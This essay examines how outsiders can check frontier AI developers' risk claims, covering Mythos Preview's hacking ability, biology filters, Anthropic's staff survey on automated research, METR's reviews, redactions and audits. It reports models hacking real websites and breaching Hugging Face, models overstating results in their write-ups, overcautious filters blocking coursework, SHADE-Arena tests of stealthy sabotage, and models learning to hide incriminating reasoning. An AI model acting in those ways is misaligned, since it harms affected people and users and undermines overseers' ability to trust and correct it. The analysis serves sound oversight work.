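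The delay gained less time than Anthropic had hoped. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within a month, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three in AISI's first test of Mythos Preview. The public could use GPT-5.5, and no catastrophe followed, though it was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Later releases did not really test McGraw's view either. In June, Anthropic offered its next model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with hacking and biology blocked, and to trusted partners as Mythos 5, without the relevant blocks. The best downloadable model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

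The predicted wave of attacks had not arrived by mid-2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing methods. These findings count against the most alarming forecasts, but they are little evidence of what attackers could have done with Mythos Preview. VulnCheck's figure also depends on people disclosing that they used AI, which attackers have no reason to do. And there was some real danger, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July with their usual safeguards off.

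### Restrictions on biology

In June, an anonymous biologist made a similar complaint about Fable 5 in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist wrote that the model's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, while Anthropic had published little evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had published the names and scores of its biosecurity tests, but not the questions, settings or model's answers.

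The biologist therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that Anthropic had made available, and found apparent errors within an hour. One question was which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. For another, the answer marked correct was a sample supposedly contaminated with a certain bacterium, but the sample's DNA matched a fungus.

These mistakes are a fair reason to inspect the other tests, but they don't suggest that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because a wrong answer key usually lowers a capable model's score. The biologist also argued that slow experiments hold back biology more than a lack of intelligence does. That argument is stronger for inventing new weapons than for copying known ones, which others have already worked out how to make.

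Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview partly answers these critics. The company said it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong protections anyway. It had relied on more than multiple-choice questions. Experts who probed the model found that it might save even specialists substantial time, and the model helped people write a better laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. However, in a trial in which biology PhDs planned a catastrophic attack with the model's help, every plan had critical shortcomings.

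This justifies some precautions, although novices in the Active Site laboratory trial gained little from earlier models. It does not justify blocking coursework. Anthropic could better defend its filters by publishing how often they block harmless questions, and it could let independent biologists examine the sensitive tests in private.

### The marketing charge

Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", and Khlaaf thought that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image. Others suspect that the warnings are meant to influence regulation. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage.

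Anthropic's warnings gained it attention, but they may also have hurt the company. Soon after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic took the model down. The anonymous biologist thought Anthropic was partly to blame. Some of the critics had interests at stake too. AISLE and Semgrep sell competing tools, Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, and a company that builds training tasks for AI developers sponsored the biologist's post.

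A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give less weight to what a company says about itself. If Anthropic would have announced a dangerous model whether or not it had one, the announcement isn't evidence of danger, but that doesn't make the danger any less likely. Readers need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. For Mythos Preview, this evidence supports the claim about building attacks and leaves the claim about finding flaws in doubt.

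Carlini and colleagues did provide a way to check many of the flaws they could not describe. For each one, they published a hash, a short code computed from a document. If anyone changes the document, the code no longer matches. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April. This prevents the company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but readers still cannot tell from the hashes how many false alarms it discarded.

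For a fair comparison, testers would run Mythos Preview, an older model and conventional security tools on the same programs with the same budget, and maintainers would judge every report without knowing which tool had produced it. To measure the danger more directly, independent testers would need to set the model against a network with active defenders. These tests could show that Anthropic was right to withhold the model only if the company also said how much hacking ability is too much to release. In May, it said only that a general release would have to wait for "far stronger safeguards".

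## A staff survey as proof that a model could not automate research

Two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, it concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees because its tests could no longer support that conclusion.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold for automated research was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. (Anthropic replaced this threshold later that month.) The company had built tests to rule this out and reported the results in the system card.

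| Task | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making code for AI chips run faster | 100 times faster | At best 190 times with the usual scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 66% |
| Forecasting from past data (hard version) | An error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
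| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects | A score of 0.6 | 0.61 |

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests, and Anthropic wrote that it was discontinuing many of them. Passing did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, because the tests were meant only to rule that ability out. But Anthropic could no longer cite a low score to argue that the model lacked it.

### The survey and the follow-up

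Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

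The staff's comments were more informative than the count because they described parts of the job that the model did badly. Staff said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and it had sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help.

Anthropic was fairly candid about the uncertainty, writing that the model was in a "gray zone" and that models in the near future would probably be able to cross the threshold. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed. The other requirement was ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. A mistaken determination would therefore have made little difference to the protections.

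Later in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said of the survey that "none of the participants believed" that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It did not mention that five had first answered differently. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

Some outsiders had already objected to the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quoted the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

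### Sixteen answers of "under 50%"

In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, under an agreement that let the company veto publication.

METR found that the lowest answer available on the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, uses the same form. Its 16 employees will all choose "unlikely" whether they each think the chance that Heron could replace a researcher is 1% or 40%. A larger survey would not help, because 1,600 people who thought the chance was 40% would choose the same answer.

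Whether the chance is 1% or 40% affects what the developer should do. At 1%, extra protections are worth having only if the harm they would prevent is more than 100 times their cost, while at 40% the threshold is 2.5 times. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, and a 40% chance is too high to rule out.

METR also thought the survey's presentation might have encouraged staff to understate the model's abilities. The survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", opened with a fairly neutral sentence stating that staff's answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 out or in. But the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to contradict the survey's wording.

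METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor problem. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. A bigger concern is that Anthropic checked only the answers that implied danger. If all five of those turned out to be unreliable, some of the other eleven probably were too, and a few of those people might have become less confident on reflection.

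METR also doubted whether staff could judge AI's effect on their work at all. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. If staff made the same error, they would overrate Opus 4.6, which makes their "unlikely" answers somewhat more reassuring. But METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate what it might do with better tools. Anthropic had deliberately included staff who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. That precaution was sensible, but it also meant asking people who knew the model less well.

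Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold. It wrote only that it would expect "many" from such a model, so readers can't tell whether the original five positive answers would have been enough if the respondents had stood by them.

### Fast progress without full automation

METR's other main objection was that a model could greatly speed up AI progress without fully automating research. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Even a perfect survey showing that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research would therefore not be enough to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

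If researchers spend 90% of their time carrying out projects and 10% choosing them, and AI reduces the time spent carrying them out to almost nothing, the same people could complete up to ten times as many projects. They might run short of computing power long before that, but the gain could still be very large even though no employee had been replaced.

Anthropic's own risk report lists extreme acceleration of AI progress as one of the dangers. The company's evidence about whether progress was accelerating was weak. It had plotted its models' improvement over time and thought progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

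Less reassuringly, staff in the survey estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half thought they were at least twice as productive. Six months later, when it had stronger models, Anthropic judged that its work as a whole was not yet twice as fast. Both could be right, since people who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. But the staff's estimates can't substitute for measuring the company's pace.

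METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Anthropic assumed that if a model could not yet automate AI research, it could not automate dangerous research elsewhere, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields.

### METR's two verdicts

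METR graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Whether METR agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

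METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was not sure the second claim followed from the first. If METR had had only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and had seen early results from MirrorCode, another programming test. Customers had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

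The lack of reports from customers is good evidence, since a company that had automated its research would have had some reason to say so. But Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model, and a developer can't wait to see what customers do with a model before deciding whether it is safe to release. This kind of evidence also reveals little about a model that only the developer's staff can use.

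METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR noted that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the review appeared. By the time outsiders had this careful assessment, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

METR had given Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The original assessed the risk report as it stood, while the updated version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advised readers to use the original.

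In the original version, METR's only criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but is not a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people ended up on "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped this criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to disclose that an answer was missing.

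The other expected change was to add the word "modest". The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's scaffold, but Anthropic left the word out when it described the question in the risk report. METR called this a minor issue, but it may matter more than that, because the experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's best result on the chip-code task. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Someone who held that view could honestly say that modest improvements would not be enough.

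METR kept all its criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument about full automation, because Anthropic could not resolve them by rewording the report.

### Evidence from later models

Several studies have since measured the kind of judgement that Anthropic's staff found missing in Opus 4.6. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The study also gave the problems to 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each one as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

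Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, and the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, February's best models would have needed roughly two to three times as much computing power as the best experts. This fits the staff's complaint about Opus 4.6 and suggests that the weakness did not last long.

The models' final scores improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's score, and ignoring the computing power used, they doubled every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so the study doesn't show whether a model could pick a problem worth solving.

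Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while estimated agreement between humans was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

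*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training technique. The researchers chose a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find one that worked as well. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 15% of the improvement that the human technique did, and Fable 5 produced 2%. Newer models that already knew of the technique did better but did not fully match it.

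Most human researchers would probably also fail to match a successful published method, and an entry-level researcher almost certainly would. The result is therefore weak evidence about the threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6. It is better evidence that models could not yet replace a whole research staff, although Epoch AI tested only one invention. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so employees who judge a model partly by its own reports could be misled.

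Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents a narrower task. They had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps. The best result anyone had claimed was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

By late 2026, models were very good at working on problems they were given but much weaker at choosing problems or inventing methods. This is close to METR's example of AI carrying out research while people direct it. The later evidence supports Anthropic's view that its models could not fully automate research, but it also makes that view a weaker reason for calling the risk low.

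Anthropic's later determinations relied less on the survey's question. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic examined the pace of progress using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Such an index can detect faster progress even when research is not fully automated, but only after that progress has produced a new model.

In its August risk report, Anthropic again placed its models below the threshold, but according to Mowshowitz, the report covered events only up to 15 July. Nine days after that cutoff, Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5, in which it wrote that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. This comparison is a reasonable way to avoid repeating every test, but it makes any conclusion about Opus 5 depend on the earlier one about Fable 5.

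In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Better evidence than a survey

METR suggested some simple improvements to the survey. Anthropic could let staff enter any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "under 1%". It could also ask more people, use neutral wording, and report how long each person had used the model and what access they had. Following up on a random selection of answers, not just the worrying ones, would also help, though METR did not propose this.

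Anthropic already had a better kind of evidence than the survey. When it examined how staff used Opus 4.6, it found "a significant number" of real tasks that the model had failed and an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. To rule out full automation, a developer only needs to show that the model keeps failing at an essential part of the job. Anthropic did not publish the number of failures or say how hard it had tried to fix them.

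A developer could test this properly, for example by giving 200 ordinary tasks from new researchers' work to both the model and recent hires, and having senior staff grade the results without knowing who did the work. If the model failed 60 of the tasks even with the best available tools, it could not replace an entry-level researcher, regardless of what the 16 staff members thought. Some tasks would have to last for weeks, because staff said Opus 4.6 had the most trouble with tasks of that length.

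A developer could measure acceleration, which that test would not do, by randomly choosing which projects may use its newest model and comparing how quickly they finish. METR also recommended tracking the efficiency of AI algorithms and spending on different parts of AI research, which might give earlier warning than the scores of finished models. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed another way to track automation, named after the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. A list of research tasks, updated with each new model, could show automation spreading through the job well before anyone would call a model a replacement for a researcher.

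## What outsiders can check in redacted risk reports

METR could criticise the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey only because Anthropic had shown it the questions. Readers of the public risk report saw a result of 0 out of 16 and could not have known that "unlikely" covered any probability up to 50%.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed. Under its July 2026 policy, at least 200 employees see the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal cuts. An external reviewer, if there is one, sees nearly everything. The public has to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence, and whether a reviewer's assessment can substitute for what was removed.

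### What Anthropic removes

Under its July policy, which was in force when it published its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic may remove text to meet legal obligations (including contracts with other companies), protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public, or protect someone's privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

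Readers can sometimes see that part of a report was redacted but not what it was about. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights.

Anthropic's earlier statements gave narrower grounds for redaction. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Under that wording, Anthropic had to weigh commercial secrecy against the public benefit. In the July policy, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, but it mentions this weighing only in the questions for external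 reviewers, so nobody outside the company does it when a report has no external reviewer.

Intellectual property is the easiest of the four grounds for redaction to apply too broadly, because almost any detail of how Anthropic trained a model could help a competitor. Many of the same details help a reader judge how capable the model is.

### METR's four criteria

METR has reviewed two reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6. METR judged the redactions in both reports by the same four criteria.

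| Criterion | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what Anthropic removed | Fairly small cuts about training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification: whether the stated reason is right | METR agreed that the text was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive | Broadly right, but METR would have added "operational security" to the reason for one cut |
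| Balance: the company's interests against the public's | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: whether the missing text affects the reviewer's disagreements with the report | Only details of how the models differed mattered to METR's assessment | The missing text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR also confirmed in 2025 that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. Public readers could not have established this themselves because they cannot see unmarked redactions.

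The material redactions in 2025 concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic wanted its argument about Opus 4 to cover Opus 4.1 as well, which made sense only if the two were similar. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but asked it to summarise them. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Readers weren't told the figure, so they had to rely on METR, which had seen it but couldn't directly verify it.

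The materiality criterion has a gap because it refers only to the reviewer's disagreements. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, removes the passage that is the main reason the reviewer accepts the report. No disagreement depends on that passage, so the redaction would count as immaterial even though the public could no longer read the best argument for the conclusion. METR avoided this problem in 2025 by reporting which redactions mattered to its assessment as a whole.

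### Evidence that was never in the text

All four criteria concern text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. They do not cover evidence that it never put in the report.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of the answers that changed METR's assessment were not in the report. For example, Anthropic had tested the model on SHADE-Arena, which measures how well a model carries out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

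The section on automated research that METR reviewed in May had no redactions. But Anthropic's argument there depended heavily on internal tests, the staff survey and internal signs of whether research was speeding up, none of which outsiders could examine. METR found that the public summaries of the survey and of the pace of progress were generally consistent with what Anthropic had shown it, but again did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

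The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. A company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the first draft, so readers may learn more from a report with many marked redactions than from one with none.

### The terms of privileged review

METR did this work under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, which let Anthropic check each review before publication. Anthropic made no changes in October 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

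Anthropic could veto a review altogether in March as well as in May. METR attributes this to the review process still being a pilot, and wants future checks to cover only confidential information. Anthropic did not veto any of these reviews, and several contain substantial criticism. But readers can't tell whether a reviewer writes more gently when the company can block publication. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. That offers some protection, since people would have noticed if an announced review never appeared.

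METR's access was also limited. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with survey respondents. In 2025, it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. METR could not publish the answers. It wanted to test them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but a single volunteer's account is weak evidence about a large company.

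The checklist still led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if training penalises them. Someone with only the public text would have had no reason to ask about this, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

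Reviews also change the report under review. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. For Opus 4.6, METR published one review of the text it received on 11 February and another of the text Anthropic had revised by 3 March. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends the first because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. The first is also more useful for judging how well Anthropic's own process works, since the revised text includes corrections that Anthropic might not have made without METR. METR (2026) also promised to review the automated-research section again if the final public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinion.

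Access to a company's files is of limited use to a reviewer if the company has not searched them, but preparing for a review can expose problems. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that this search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. METR had reviewed Opus 4.6's sabotage risk in March without knowing about the January incident, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

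### The August 2026 report

Anthropic must obtain an external review only once a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic judges that no model has crossed it, as it did in August, it does not need a review even for a "significantly redacted" report, meaning one whose conclusions public readers could not meaningfully assess.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that it had not. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next report.

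The rules for such a review are better than the terms of the pilot. Reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to maintain its legal rights. They could not have any financial interest in the company or close personal relationship with anyone there, and they could publish anything except confidential information. That seems to rule out a general veto. Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days, which may be too short. METR took about three weeks to review the Opus 4.6 report but about ten weeks for the 2025 pilot, and the August report is 186 pages.

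Anthropic instead published a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticized the complete redaction of an incident that was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not restore the incident.

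Mythos 5 may have had broader access to internal records than METR did, but Anthropic had trained it, and the report was partly about whether models like it could be trusted. Its criticism deserves more weight than its praise, because a reviewer biased towards Anthropic would have been unlikely to invent it. Nobody outside the company can judge how much the missing incident matters. Mowshowitz found several of Anthropic's claims about misaligned models hard to evaluate from outside, and his fairly favourable opinion of the report depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

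The largest known error in Anthropic's February report was an omission that an outside reviewer could have missed even in the unredacted text. The company's biological filters had been off on its contractor platforms since May 2025, but it had not considered those platforms when it assessed the risk. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

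Anthropic's later search for misuse on these platforms is also hard to check. Anthropic scanned about 133 million exchanges with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A public reader cannot tell what Sonnet 5 missed, and access to the transcripts would only partly solve this. If a reviewer read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and found no misuse, the true misuse rate among unflagged exchanges could still be as high as about 0.1% (3 / 3,000, at 95% confidence), or 133,000 exchanges. For a better estimate, the reviewer would need to run a different detector over the whole set and compare the results.

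### A review from public evidence alone

In September 2026, a group of researchers without special access assessed Anthropic's determination that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it, but objected to how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

Anthropic had relied mostly on experts who tried to use the model and found its strategic judgement and original ideas lacking. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If 30% of qualified chemists would have noticed a serious danger, a panel of three would have about a 34% chance (0.7³) of including none of them, compared with about 3% for a panel of ten (0.7¹⁰). Even if all three chemists saw no serious danger, that would therefore be fairly weak evidence that there was none.

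The researchers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources on a task that involved designing RNA sequences. Human experts could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The researchers priced the tokens at $50, using the rate for the related model Fable 5.1, and the experts' time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the experts received 2 to 10 times more resources than the model.

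The researchers' own figures give a larger gap. Two hours at $150 an hour cost $300, and three hours at $250 an hour cost $750, which is 6 to 15 times the model's $50. The researchers may have included the cost of the graphics processor, but it would have had to add $100 to the model's cost to lower the ratio from 6 to 2.

Comparing the cost of an attempt with the budget in Anthropic's threat model matters more than comparing it with the experts' pay. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars, and $1 million would pay for 20,000 attempts at $50 each. Extra attempts might not help much, and the researchers acknowledged they could not be certain the model had underperformed. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the model's scores at different numbers of tokens.

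Their most serious objection was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its conclusion about these weapons, although it had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. The researchers cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of what an outside assessor could do. They wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind the determination, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. Readers would then learn, for instance, whether the three chemists had agreed with one another.

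The researchers' agreement with Anthropic means only that the published evidence supports the conclusion. They could not tell whether Anthropic had left out contrary evidence, and checking for that is the main thing a reviewer with access could add.

### What a public reader can verify

Anthropic's newer evidence on automated research makes its reporting clearer but no easier to check. CoBench, an internal test, measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8%.

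Critics had wanted OpenAI to state this kind of criterion for o3. Readers can see that Model 2 is well below the cutoff and can track the gap as it narrows in later reports. But they can't run the test themselves, because the problems come from inside the company and they can't use Model 2. They also have to trust Anthropic that 85% is the right cutoff.

| Claim in a risk report | Can a public reader verify it? | Why |
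|---|---|---|
| The report is recent enough to meet the policy | Yes | The August report covers events up to 15 July and appeared on 14 August, exactly the 30 days allowed |
| The conclusion follows from the published evidence | Yes | Readers can check the reasoning and the arithmetic |
| The threshold has the same wording as in the last report | Yes | Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes |
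| Anthropic has marked every redaction | Partly | Readers can count the marks, but only someone with the full text can look for unmarked cuts |
| A released model cannot do a certain task | Partly | Outsiders can try the task, but safeguards may interfere |
| A new model is similar to an older one | Partly | Outsiders can compare released models, but not how Anthropic trained them |
| An unreleased model scored 62.8% on an internal test | No | Outsiders have neither the model nor the test |
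| Nobody misused the unfiltered models | No | The transcripts are private |
| A fully redacted incident does not change the level of risk | No | Readers don't know what happened |

Public readers can check a report's arguments much better than its facts, and they have the least information about unreleased models. This problem is growing because developers increasingly use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or never release them.

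### Audits

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

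Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. Unlike the White House accord, it is law, and a company cannot decide that a particular report doesn't need outside scrutiny.

An audit may still reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic already promises to commission a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time and disclosed each redaction without considering whether three chemists were enough. To check a company's conclusion about whether a model crossed a threshold, auditors would need the unredacted evidence, access to unreleased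 models, the expertise to question the tests, and the freedom to publish their disagreements.
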